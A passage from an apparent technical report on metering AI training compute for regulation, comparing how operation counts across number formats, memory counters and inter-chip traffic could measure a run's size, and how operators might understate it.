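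132 × 256 × (1.98 × 10^9) ≈ 67 × 10^12 FLOP/s

This is about 6% of the chip's combined peak. If the operator of the reference run moved all the work to these units and still achieved 40% utilisation, the run would take 3.6 years instead of 89 days. Even at perfect utilisation it would take almost a year and a half. NVIDIA's specifications also list a 16-bit rate for the general units that is twice as high, which would halve both of these times. To hide the run and still finish in 89 days, the operator would need 7 to 15 times as many chips.

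So metering only the tensor cores is enough to catch a run of 10^26 operations on a cluster of this size, but it is less adequate for the European threshold. Over the 89 days, the general units of 32,768 H100s could perform up to 1.7 × 10^25 operations in FP32. The cores can issue instructions to both kinds of unit in parallel, so hidden work could run alongside declared work. Nobody would reach that peak in practice, but a verifier that wants a strict upper bound must either add 1.7 × 10^25 to the reading or count the general units too. Counting them is probably better, since NVIDIA's profiler already counts their multiplications and additions.

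### Why integer operations must count

The A100, NVIDIA's leading chip before the H100, shows what a meter would miss if it counted only floating-point operations.

| Format on the A100 | Unit | Peak, trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | General units | 19.5 |
| TF32 | Tensor cores | 156 |
| BF16 | Tensor cores | 312 |
| INT8 | Tensor cores | 624 |

The fastest format in the table is an integer format. If a developer could train entirely in INT8, a counter that covered only floating-point operations would read zero while the chip worked at up to twice its BF16 speed. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) cites two INT8 methods, SwitchBack and JetFire, among the work that made 8-bit training of language models practical, and some early 4-bit experiments used INT4. NVIDIA's tensor cores supported INT8 and INT4 in 2018, four years before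 they supported FP8.

California's SB 53 already counts integer operations, but its wording is too broad for a meter because chips also use integer arithmetic to calculate memory addresses, which is unrelated to the size of the model. The specification should cover integer multiply-adds in the matrix units and exclude address calculations.

Pedersen and colleagues define the existing tensor-activity counter in terms of floating-point instructions and tested it only on floating-point formats. Before relying on it, a designer should run a known INT8 workload and check whether the reading goes up.

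### How far training has moved to 8 and 4 bits

The choice of format would matter little if everybody still trained in BF16, as most developers probably did until recently. *InfiR2* (September 2025) still called BF16 the de facto standard for large models. A few months earlier, Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) had projected that FP8 could become the standard by about 2028.

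FP8 may have spread faster than that. In *AI Chip Sales*, its database of chip shipments, Epoch AI now says it understands that major laboratories widely use 8-bit formats for training. Direct evidence is scarce because the leading developers publish little. In its 2025 analysis, Epoch could identify the training format of only 272 of 837 notable models.

The public record on 4-bit training is better, mostly thanks to NVIDIA. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the first public case of 4-bit training on that many tokens. By the 6ND rule, this took about 7 × 10^23 operations. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), published nine months later, describes a model with 55 billion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took about 6.6 × 10^24 operations. NVIDIA believes this is the largest stable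 NVFP4 run so far. It is below the European threshold and a fifteenth the size of the reference run.

All of these runs mixed number formats. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA kept the last 16 of the 108 layers, the attention projections and several other parts in higher precision. According to the model card, these parts used BF16 or MXFP8, an 8-bit format, so the run mixed three bit lengths. Such exceptions seem necessary for now. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model into NVFP4, training broke down after 300 billion tokens, so they kept the last 15% of the network in BF16.

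The mix of number formats can also change during a run. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a small language model that was trained in NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion tokens and then in BF16 on a schedule that ended at 6 trillion.

A developer's statement that it trained "in FP8" is little evidence of which formats its chips used. *the state of fp8 training* (2025) reports that its writer had long assumed the phrase meant most components were in FP8, but found this to be far from true. The software's format setting can also mislead. Pedersen and colleagues found that NVIDIA's matrix library sometimes sends TF32 work to kernels that make heavy use of the FP16 hardware. The meter therefore has to record the format in which the chip multiplies. It should identify that format from the inputs to the multiplication, because a chip may store weights in BF16, multiply in NVFP4 and add up the results in FP32.

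### Four ways to combine formats

The simplest method, **raw counting**, gives every operation a weight of one, whatever its format. The reading stays the same when a developer changes only the format, which satisfies the first test for a counter.

A 4-bit operation should count for nearly as much as a 16-bit one because, although it is less precise, it does nearly as much for the model in training, at least with the recipes tested so far. NVIDIA took three checkpoints of Nemotron 3 Ultra, switched everything to 16-bit BF16 and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. The training loss, which measures the model's prediction error, differed from that of the 4-bit NVFP4 run by less than 0.4% on average. Agrusa and colleagues compared whole runs of a trillion tokens, and their best NVFP4 recipe finished within 0.81% of BF16's loss on one model and 1.2% on another.

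Raw counts can overstate the work when a chip builds one long multiplication out of several short ones. For example, splitting two 16-bit numbers into 8-bit halves turns one multiplication into four. This overcount is safe for a ceiling, but an honest operator would need to explain it.

**Weighting by bit length.** US export controls rate chips by "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-adds per second × bit length

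The definition in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, uses the bit length of the longer of the two inputs. It sums over all the processing units on the chip at peak speed, using whichever number format gives the highest result. It excludes the higher speeds that makers advertise for sparse matrices, which chips reach by skipping some of the zeros.

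One of the thresholds for an export licence is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. A chip can reach it with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. The A100 scores 4,992 with either 16-bit formats (312 × 16) or INT8 (624 × 8), and the H100 scores about 15,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) still uses TPP. Since January 2026, the agency has considered exports to China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and it meets other conditions. Independent laboratories must confirm the specifications on samples from each shipment.

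Weighting operations by bit length makes good sense for rating chips. Halving the bit length usually doubles the speed, so the score stays about the same and a maker can't change it much by advertising a different format. But the same weighting would understate the size of a training run that uses low-precision formats. A run entirely in NVFP4 would score a quarter as much as a BF16 run with the same number of operations, although the two models would be almost equally good.

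**Share of peak used.** A third option is to report how hard the chips worked relative to what they could have done. With several formats there is no single peak, so Pedersen and colleagues combine them:

effective peak = total operations ÷ (sum over formats of operations ÷ peak in that format)

The denominator is the time the work would take if the chip ran each format at full speed. The tensor-activity counter gives roughly this share without a record of the formats. But the verifier must know the mix of formats to turn the share into a total, because the correct peak speed depends on the mix.

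**H100 equivalents.** The last method converts each chip's hours into H100 hours. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to disclose regularly how they divide their compute between research, customers and other uses. Companies would convert their hours on GB200s, TPUs, Trainium chips and H100s to this unit, add them up, and publish the conversion ratios.

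How many H100s a chip is worth depends on the number format used to compare them. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which makes Google's TPUv7 worth about 2.3 H100s. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, instead uses total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies operations per second by bit length. Epoch says the choice rarely matters because speed usually scales inversely with bit length, and both methods give about 2.5 for a GB200.

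The choice of number format matters a great deal when one chip lacks a format that another supports. The H100 has no FP4 hardware, so a GB200 counts as about 5 H100s if each chip is rated at its fastest format. The H200 also lacks FP4 hardware. IFP, a US think tank, estimated that unrestricted H200 exports to China would cut the American advantage in compute to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopt FP4.

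### One mixed run under each method

Take a version of the reference run on GB200s, with the same 10^26 model operations. The chips perform 20% of them in BF16, 20% in FP8 and 60% in NVFP4, with no padding or recomputation. The GB200's peaks in these formats are 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 TFLOP/s. The effective peak is

1 ÷ (0.2 ÷ 2,500 + 0.2 ÷ 5,000 + 0.6 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 5,560 TFLOP/s

Suppose each chip achieves 1,850 TFLOP/s, the figure in NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy*. The run then takes 15 million chip-hours at 33% of the effective peak.

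For comparison, take a smaller run of 6 × 10^25 operations, entirely in BF16 on H100s at 40% utilisation. It takes 42 million chip-hours.

| Method | Mixed run on GB200s | BF16 run on H100s | Which looks larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw operations | 10 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | Mixed |
| Weighted by bit length (16 bits = 1) | 4.5 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | BF16 |
| Share of peak used | 33% | 40% | BF16 |
| H100-equivalent hours, 8-bit peaks | 38 million | 42 million | BF16 |
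| H100-equivalent hours, fastest format of each chip | 76 million | 42 million | Mixed |

The mixed run trained the larger model by any ordinary understanding, but it ranks second in three of the five rows. Bit weighting cuts its total by 55%, because its operations average 7.2 bits instead of 16. With a threshold of 10^26, a developer could bring a run twice that size under the limit by changing the mix of number formats.

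Share of peak has the same flaw, but it is harder to see. If the verifier multiplies the mixed run's 33% by the running time and the chip's BF16 peak, it gets 4.5 × 10^25 again. If it uses the NVFP4 peak to be safe, it gets 1.8 × 10^26. The true total is between these figures, and the verifier can find it only with a breakdown by format.

H100 equivalents are also hard to interpret because chips gain much less from short formats than their peak speeds suggest. NVIDIA measured a speed-up over BF16 of 1.33 times with FP8 and 1.59 times with NVFP4, compared with 2 and 4 times at peak. *Dory1.0-4B* reports a gain of about 20% from NVFP4. According to *Low precision training*, a set of technical notes, NVIDIA put the gain from DeepSeek's FP8 method at only 38%. A conversion based on FP4 peaks therefore usually overstates the work a GB200 does.

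The raw count is the clear choice for a threshold written in operations. H100 equivalents and TPP suit inventories of how much computing capacity somebody owns. The meter should still keep a separate subtotal for each format and let the verifier add them up. This takes a few extra counters on the chip, and it lets the verifier recalculate old readings without new hardware if a legislature later decides to weight the formats. The subtotals reveal something about the developer's training recipe, so the operator may prefer to have the chip release only the sum.

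### When a new unit or format appears

New number formats arrive faster than anyone can replace the installed hardware. According to Peake's timeline, NVIDIA introduced tensor cores in 2017 and added support for INT8 and INT4 to them in 2018, TF32 in 2020, FP8 in 2022 and FP4 in 2024. Any list of formats in a regulation will probably be out of date within two or three years.

US export controls have already had to change which number formats they count. For more than a decade, the government rated computers by a formula called Composite Theoretical Performance, which included operations on short numbers. Makers then added multimedia instructions to cheap processors, and these were very well suited to short operations. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the old formula overstated the scientific capability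 of such machines by as much as a factor of two. The replacement counted only 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, weighted 0.9 on vector processors and 0.3 on others. That was reasonable for the weapons simulations and scientific work of the time, but the formula would give no weight to the BF16, FP8 and FP4 arithmetic used to train language models today.

The 2006 formula was tied to one number format and a particular kind of processor. A meter's rule should instead cover any multiplication or addition, on numbers of any length, in any unit that software can direct. TPP comes close, since it applies to multiply-adds of any bit length and adds up all the processing units.

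The specification also needs a default for whatever the meter doesn't recognise. If a familiar unit runs an instruction in a new format, the meter should add it to a subtotal for unknown formats, and the verifier should assume the instruction performed the largest number of operations it could. If a whole unit has no counter, the verifier should assume it ran at its peak for as long as the chip was on. Both assumptions tend to overstate the count, and the operator can have them lifted once the maker has documented the new feature and an independent laboratory has tested it.

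Such a default adds little to the total for a small unit. On the H100, applying it to the general units would add 6% of the chip's combined peak, or up to about 12% at their 16-bit rate. For a new matrix unit it would add far too much, since the verifier would have to count every idle hour as training at full speed. Makers who want to sell to regulated customers would then have a good reason to include a counter with the new unit.

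## Memory occupancy and memory traffic

NVIDIA's chips already have counters for memory occupancy, the number of bytes held in memory at one moment, and memory traffic, the number of bytes read and written over a period. Both are candidates for measuring the size of a training run because a large model needs a lot of each.

### What training keeps in memory

Training a model takes far more memory than storing its weights. *ZeRO* (2019), which set out the usual way of counting this memory, gives the example of GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its weights take up 3 GB at 16 bits each, yet the standard software of the time could not train the model on a chip with 32 GB.

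The weight update takes up most of the extra memory. Adam, the usual optimiser (the rule for changing the weights), keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. In mixed-precision training, the chip multiplies 16-bit weights but applies the updates to a separate 32-bit copy, because many updates are too small to change a 16-bit number.

| Held in memory | Bytes per parameter | Reference run, per model copy |
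|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 1 TB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 1 TB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 2 TB |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 | 4 TB |
| Total | 16 | 8 TB |

The reference run spreads each model copy over 128 H100s with 80 GB each. The 8 TB fills 62.5 GB of every chip and leaves 17.5 GB, mainly for activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Activation memory depends on the number of tokens in progress and on how much the developer recomputes instead of storing. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports that recomputing every block of a model cut activation memory by nearly two thirds and peak memory by about a quarter, but slowed training by about a fifth.

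Serving needs no gradients, running averages or 32-bit copy of the weights. With 8-bit weights, the reference model takes 0.5 TB and fits in one server of eight H100s. Training needs sixteen times as much memory, so it seems a verifier could use the difference to distinguish training from serving.

### Why occupancy doesn't reveal model size

The figure of 16 bytes is only a convention. Tao and colleagues keep their gradients in 32 bits and count 18 bytes. *ZeRO-Infinity* (2021) counts 20, and *MegaTrain* (2026) counts a minimum of 12 because it leaves out the 32-bit copy of the weights. The reference run could therefore need 6 to 10 TB per copy. Some optimisers need even less because they store 4 or 2 bytes per parameter instead of Adam's 8, according to *Memory Efficient Mixed-Precision Optimizers* (2023). Even someone who knows the settings can't predict the total exactly. The predictions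 in *GPU Memory Prediction for Multimodal Model Training* (2025) for a 7-billion-parameter model were off by 9% to 13% on average.

These differences are small next to the effect of sharding, which means dividing the stored data among chips so that each holds only a part. In the table above, all 256 copies of the model hold their own 32-bit weights and running averages. Developers can instead split these 12 bytes among the copies:

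bytes per parameter in each copy = 4 + 12 ÷ number of copies

With 256 copies this gives 4.05 bytes per parameter, so each chip holds about 16 GB of the model's data instead of 62.5 GB. If the developer also splits the weights and gradients across the whole cluster, each chip permanently holds only 0.24 GB, but it must fetch the other pieces of each layer when it needs them. The cluster's total can be anywhere from 8 TB to 2,000 TB for the same model and number of operations.

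Sharding doesn't necessarily slow training. Tao and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model on eight of NVIDIA's newer B300 chips. Dividing the experts among the chips cut peak memory from 129 to 78 GiB per chip, and throughput rose by 1%.

Data can also be moved off the chip. MegaTrain trains models of more than 100 billion parameters on a single GPU. Even a 70-billion-parameter model needs at least 840 GB, so most of the data has to be stored elsewhere. The PCIe link to the host computer limits this kind of offloading. Tao and colleagues calculated that one layer of their model produced activations at 384 GB/s, about six times what the link can carry. But the optimiser's data, which comes to 47 GB per chip in the reference run, has to move only once per step. At the 53 GB/s that they measured on an H100 host, the transfer would take about one second of a 3.7-second step, if the host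 could keep up with all eight of its chips. An operator could then move three quarters of the 8 TB off the chips and slow the run by perhaps a quarter.

In mixture-of-experts models, memory use is a weaker guide to the number of operations, even when nothing leaves the chip, because inactive experts take up memory without adding operations. The largest model that Tao and colleagues list as a regular configuration has 1.2 trillion parameters, of which 58 billion are active. At 16 bytes per parameter, it would need 2.4 times as much memory as the reference model but less than an eighth as many operations per token.

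Serving a model can fill memory as fully as training can. When a model generates text, it caches data about every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of this cache as 256 KB per token for Qwen3-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters. If the reference model needed only that much, about 29 million tokens, or fewer than 300 conversations of 100,000 tokens each, would raise its memory use from 0.5 TB to 8 TB.

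The software may also reserve the memory before any customer arrives. Siavashi and colleagues ran vLLM, a widely used serving program, set to use 92% of the chip's memory. vLLM reserves this share when it starts and fills it with cache later. On an 80 GB H100, that would be about 74 GB for a model of almost any size, more than the 62.5 GB of training data in the reference run. High memory use isn't unusual anyway. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that half of the GPUs in one cluster used for developing language models were using more than three quarters of their memory.

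Even an exact measurement of the model's size would give only N in the 6ND rule, not D, the number of training tokens. The reference run needs as much memory on its first day as on its 89th, and it would need the same amount if it trained on a tenth of the tokens.

### What the memory counters measure

Memory traffic, unlike occupancy, adds up over time, as operations do. But several available readings have similar names, and only one of them counts bytes moved.

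| Reading on NVIDIA chips | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Memory used | Bytes that software has reserved |
| Memory utilisation | Share of the time in which the memory was in use |
| DRAM active | Share of cycles in which the memory interface was transferring data |
| DRAM bytes read and written | Bytes that passed between the chip's L2 cache and its memory |

"Memory utilisation" measures the share of time that memory is being read or written, not how full it is. *AIMeter* (2025) compares it to the time a pantry door is open, and "DRAM active" to the time the chef spends carrying ingredients. Multiplying the DRAM-active share by peak bandwidth and running time gives an estimate of the bytes moved, much as tensor-active cycles can be used to estimate operations. Rahman and Tajdari used the first two readings, along with power and other signals, to classify workloads, not to measure a run's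 size.

Memory traffic readings from different makers' chips aren't directly comparable. *Estimating GPU Roofline Arithmetic Intensity with Off-the-Shelf LLMs and Compiler Artifacts* (Bolet, Georgakoudis and colleagues, 2026) points out that NVIDIA's counters measure transfers between the L2 cache and memory, whereas those on AMD's MI300X measure requests from the L2 cache towards another cache. The AMD count includes requests that the other cache serves without going to memory, so it can exceed the traffic that reached memory.

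### The roofline model

How much traffic a workload needs depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte moved to or from memory. Engineers use the roofline model to relate intensity to speed:

attainable throughput = the smaller of peak throughput and (intensity × memory bandwidth)

At low intensity, the chip waits for data and is memory-bound. At high intensity, its arithmetic units are the limit and it is compute-bound. The two limits are equal at the balance point. *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (2025) gives the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 TB/s, so in 16-bit arithmetic the balance point is

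(989 × 10^12 FLOP/s) ÷ (3.35 × 10^12 bytes/s) ≈ 295 operations per byte

The balance point varies between versions of the chip. Siavashi and colleagues calculated a balance point of 214 for the H100 NVL, which has faster memory and a lower peak throughput.

The intensity of a matrix multiplication follows from the 2mnk rule for its operations. If the chip reads both inputs (m × k and k × n) once and writes the result once, at two bytes per number, it moves 2(mk + kn + mn) bytes, so

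intensity = mnk ÷ (mk + kn + mn)

Suppose the reference model has a 16,384 × 16,384 weight matrix, the developer splits it among eight chips, and each chip processes 4,000 tokens at a time. Then m is 4,000, k is 16,384 and n is 2,048, so the intensity is about 1,250. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) explains that splitting a matrix lowers the intensity, but here it is still four times the balance point.

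When the same model generates text for a single user, it processes one token at a time, so m is 1. The intensity falls to about 1 because the chip must read every two-byte weight to do two operations with it. An H100 can therefore reach at most 3.35 TFLOP/s, a third of one per cent of its peak.

Serving many users together reduces memory traffic per request, because the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. In this example the multiplication would reach the balance point at about 350 simultaneous requests. But every request has its own cache, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that attention therefore stays memory-bound during generation at any batch size. A service as a whole can still become compute-bound, as DeepSeek-V3 did in the simulations of *LIMINAL* (2025) when it served large batches of short texts.

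### Why the total bytes are a poor measure of training

High arithmetic intensity speeds up training but makes byte counts a poor measure of a run's size. Large matrix multiplications reuse each byte hundreds of times, and the exact number depends on the software and the chip, so two runs with identical operations can have very different traffic.

Batch size alone has a large effect on intensity. If each chip in the example above processes 1,000 tokens at a time instead of 4,000, the intensity drops from about 1,250 to 650. The chip moves nearly twice as many bytes for the same operations because it reads the weights four times as often.

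Caches also affect total memory traffic, since data still in the cache doesn't have to be read from memory again. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) found that shrinking the L2 cache to a sixteenth of its size increased memory accesses by up to four times during prefill, the stage of serving in which the model reads the user's prompt. Prefill resembles the forward pass of training because it processes many tokens at once. Memory accesses hardly changed during generation, because it has little data to reuse.

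Developers also reduce traffic through kernel fusion, which combines several steps into one program so that intermediate results never leave the chip. A single attention head processing 8,192 tokens produces a table of 67 million scores, or 134 MB at 16 bits. Older software wrote this table to memory and read it back, which the fused programs in common use today avoid. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Wavelet Convolutions via I/O-Aware Reformulation* (2026) used NVIDIA's byte counters to measure fusion in a different type of neural-network layer and found that traffic fell by a factor of 2.5 to 2.7. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) found that measured traffic for the same calculation in physics code on a GB200 ranged from about 1 to 2.75 times the minimum, depending on the implementation.

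A mixture-of-experts layer can perform the same number of operations as an ordinary layer but generate far more memory traffic. Tao and colleagues compare the two theoretically for a layer with 64 experts, of which each token uses four. If the batch uses every expert, the chip must read 16 times as many weights for the same arithmetic. The difference in total traffic is smaller because the chip also moves activations.

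A verifier can't easily correct for any of this. Bolet and colleagues asked three AI models to predict the number of operations and the memory traffic of GPU programs from the source code and compiled instructions, without running them. Depending on the model, 59% to 88% of the predictions for operations were within a factor of 1.2 of the measured value, but only 36% to 40% of those for memory traffic were, mainly because traffic depends on what is in the cache.

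### Measured traffic in training and serving

There seem to be no public measurements of memory traffic for a whole large training run. The closest substitute is measurements of prefill. On an H100 NVL, Siavashi and colleagues found that the main matrix multiplications used 92% of the chip's compute throughput during prefill and 7.9% during generation. Generation used about 64% of the memory bandwidth, or 2.5 TB/s. They tested generation with only one to eight requests at a time, which keeps its compute figure low.

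Prefill can also use a lot of memory bandwidth. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) measured the share of available read bandwidth used during serving, and the averages in four tests were 33% to 66% for prefill and 48% to 77% for generation. These ranges overlap, so a chip using 60% of its bandwidth could be doing either.

These figures allow a rough estimate for the reference cluster. The large multiplications in the example had an intensity of about 1,250, but a whole training run must have a lower intensity because it also includes memory-bound work such as normalisation and the weight update. At an overall intensity of 300, training would use 39% of the bandwidth, which is within the range measured for prefill. For serving, the estimate assumes 64% of the bandwidth and 5% utilisation.

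| 32,768 H100s for 89 days | Operations | Bytes moved |
|---|---|---|
| Reference run at 1,250 operations per byte | 10^26 | 0.8 × 10^23 |
| Reference run at 300 operations per byte | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| Serving | 1.3 × 10^25 | 5.4 × 10^23 |

The serving cluster performs about an eighth as many operations as a training run of 10^26 operations but moves between 1.6 and 7 times as many bytes, so a meter that counted only bytes would give it the higher reading. The training run's byte count varies by a factor of four, depending on how many operations it performs per byte moved, which the verifier doesn't know.

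### Memory readings as supporting evidence

Memory occupancy and memory traffic don't follow training scale closely enough to replace a count of operations, and neither is especially hard to manipulate. An operator can raise occupancy by reserving memory it doesn't need and lower it by sharding or offloading. It can raise traffic by copying data needlessly. Lowering traffic is harder because every multiplication needs inputs, but training needs so few bytes per operation that even an accurate total may look small.

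An owner can also tamper with the counters, so *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a memory test that doesn't rely on them. The verifier has the chip compute a hash (a short fingerprint) of a large amount of data and times the answer. Data arrives dozens of times faster from the chip's own memory than from the host, so a late answer suggests that the data wasn't in the chip's memory.

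A verifier might use this test to check that a supposedly idle chip is idle. If test data fills 70 GB of an H100's memory, the chip has no room for the 62.5 GB that each chip holds in the unsharded reference run. Moving that data out first would take more than a second at 53 GB/s, which should be noticeable in the timing. But the test would miss a run sharded down to a few gigabytes per chip, and Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as rough indicators of use, not proof.

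Memory occupancy probably reveals more private information than memory traffic, because a verifier who also knows how the developer shards a model could use occupancy to estimate the model's number of parameters. Traffic mostly reflects how efficient the software is, but developers may still want to protect it. Penrose, the system that Davies helped design, for example, encrypts its performance counters before they leave the customer's machine.

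A designer should therefore leave both memory occupancy and memory traffic out of the calculation of a run's size. A running total of traffic is still worth including, because the counter already exists and operations per byte can serve as a check on the operation count. The total should be counted in blocks, because a 64-bit counter of single bytes would fill up after 64 days at the H100's full bandwidth, before the end of the reference run. A counter of 64-byte blocks would last about 11 years. For occupancy, an occasional reading is enough to check whether a declared model could fit on the declared chips.

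## Bytes sent between chips

Memory traffic stays inside one chip, so even an exact total can't show whether the chip worked alone or with thousands of others. Traffic between chips might show this. A single H100 would need about 8,000 years for the reference run, so thousands of chips have to exchange data to train the same weights together. If the 256 copies of the model never exchanged data, the result would be 256 different models, each trained with only about 4 × 10^23 operations. O'Gara and colleagues call high-bandwidth communication between chips a key requirement for training the most advanced systems.

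### Gradients sent between copies

Splitting the training text among copies of the model is called data parallelism. A chip in the reference run holds 500 billion ÷ 128 ≈ 3.9 billion parameters, whose gradients take up 7.8 GB at 16 bits each. At every step, it must average them with those of its 255 counterparts in the other copies. A common method arranges the 256 chips in a ring. They pass partial sums around until each chip has the finished average for one slice of the gradients, then pass the finished slices around until every chip has them all. Each chip sends nearly 7.8 GB on each of the two trips:

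2 × 7.8 GB ≈ 15.6 GB per step

15.6 GB × 2.08 million steps ≈ 32 PB over the run (1 PB is 10^15 bytes)

Adding up all the chips and substituting the 6ND rule gives the cluster's total:

bytes sent ≈ C × bytes per gradient ÷ (3 × tokens per copy per step)

The total for the reference run is about 10^21 bytes. It is proportional to the training compute C, as a measure of scale should be, but it also depends on the other two quantities, which the developer chooses and the verifier doesn't know. Every row of this table describes a run of 10^26 model operations.

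| Change to the reference run | Gradient traffic per chip per step | Over the run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 GB | 32 PB |
| Batch of 32 million tokens instead of 16 million | 15.6 GB | 16 PB |
| 8-bit gradients | 7.8 GB | 16 PB |
| 32-bit gradients | 31 GB | 65 PB |
| 256 chips per copy, 128 copies | 7.8 GB | 16 PB |
| 64 chips per copy, 512 copies | 31 GB | 65 PB |
| Switches add up the gradients | 7.8 GB | 16 PB |
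| Weights also sharded across the copies | 23 GB | 49 PB |

With 64 chips per copy, the developer would have to shard the optimiser's data to fit it in memory. Sharding the weights as well adds traffic because each chip must fetch them for the forward pass and again for the backward pass. Combining the larger batch, 8-bit gradients and 256 chips per copy would cut the data sent to 4 PB per chip, an eighth of the original figure. A developer might make all of these choices for ordinary engineering reasons unrelated to the meter.

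### Traffic inside a copy

The 128 chips that share a copy also exchange data, and they send much more of it. Suppose the developer arranges them as 16 groups of eight, with each group in one server. A model with the 16,384 × 16,384 weight matrices from the previous section's example represents each token by 16,384 numbers. It needs about 160 layers to reach 500 billion parameters, so each group handles ten layers.

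**Tensor parallelism** splits every weight matrix among the eight chips of a group. Each chip computes part of the result, and the eight must then add their parts together. In the usual scheme they do this twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. By the ring method, each chip sends

4 × 2 × (7 ÷ 8) × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 229 KB per token per layer

With 62,500 tokens and ten layers, that makes 143 GB per step, nine times the gradient traffic.

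**Pipeline parallelism** gives each group of chips its own layers. A group passes 16,384 numbers per token to the next group and later sends an error signal of the same size back to the previous one. If the eight chips share the sending, each sends only about 0.5 GB per step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) notes that this traffic grows in proportion to the model's width, while computation grows with the square of the width. Chips training larger models therefore send fewer bytes per operation.

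**Expert parallelism** applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose experts sit on different chips. The software sends each token's numbers to the chosen experts and collects the results, then does the same in reverse during the backward pass:

bytes per token per layer = 4 × experts per token × width × bytes per number

The reference model has no experts. A variant with the same width and depth that sent each token to eight experts on other chips would add about 82 GB of traffic per chip per step.

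| Way of dividing the work | Sent per chip per step | Over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Data, 256 copies | 15.6 GB | 32 PB |
| Tensor, 8 chips | 143 GB | 300 PB |
| Pipeline, 16 groups | 0.5 GB | 1 PB |
| Expert (variant only) | 82 GB | 170 PB |

The reference run's total depends mostly on the developer's choice of tensor parallelism, which accounts for about 90% of it. If the developer used 32 groups of four chips instead, tensor traffic would fall from 143 GB to 61 GB per step with no change in the operations.

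### Training that rarely synchronises

Researchers have also found ways to train with far less communication. The best known is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each with at least one full copy of the model. Each learner trains on its own for H steps, then calculates how much its weights have changed since the last exchange. The learners average these changes, and a second optimiser uses the average to update the shared weights.

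Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that exchanging updates only once every H steps cuts the total traffic between learners by a factor of H but doesn't lower the peak, because each exchange still covers the whole model. A later version of DiLoCo lowers the peak too, by sending fragments of the model at different times. Their own version also lets learners run at different speeds, so a failure in one doesn't stop the others. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) goes further by dropping the requirement that all workers hold identical copies of the model after an exchange.

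*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports reducing the bandwidth needed in a simulation with eight data centres from 198 to 0.84 Gbit/s. It also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pre-training a 107-billion-parameter model over a 1 Gbit/s network.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet. At most 20 participants contributed to each exchange, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. They exchanged updates every 30 steps using SparseLoCo, a compression method from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). SparseLoCo sends 64 of every 4,096 numbers in an update, using 2 bits for each number and 12 bits for its position. That averages 0.22 bits per parameter, 146 times fewer than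 the uncompressed 32. Each participant therefore uploaded about 2 GB per exchange instead of 288 GB. Participants computed for 20 minutes for every 70 seconds of communication.

Compression can shrink pipeline traffic as well. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes a 100-billion-parameter model split among single A100s in five US data centres, where compression cut each transfer from 140.6 MB to 2.2 MB. The run stopped after 1.1 billion tokens, so it shows that the system works but not that it can produce a good large model.

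By the 6ND rule, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/200 of the reference run. Epoch AI thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible but doubts that volunteer networks will gather enough chips this decade. A large company or a state with several data centres wouldn't have that problem. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* uses a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run with 4 trillion active parameters to test how far distributed training could go.

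Synchronising rarely may make training less efficient. Research that Epoch AI cites found that going from one learner to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. A simple extrapolation to 10,000 learners implies six times as many operations for the same quality. Douillard, Rush and colleagues saw little difference with eight learners. Their 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 with ordinary training, though such averages may be too coarse to reveal the loss of a third of the compute. An operation counter would still record all the work.

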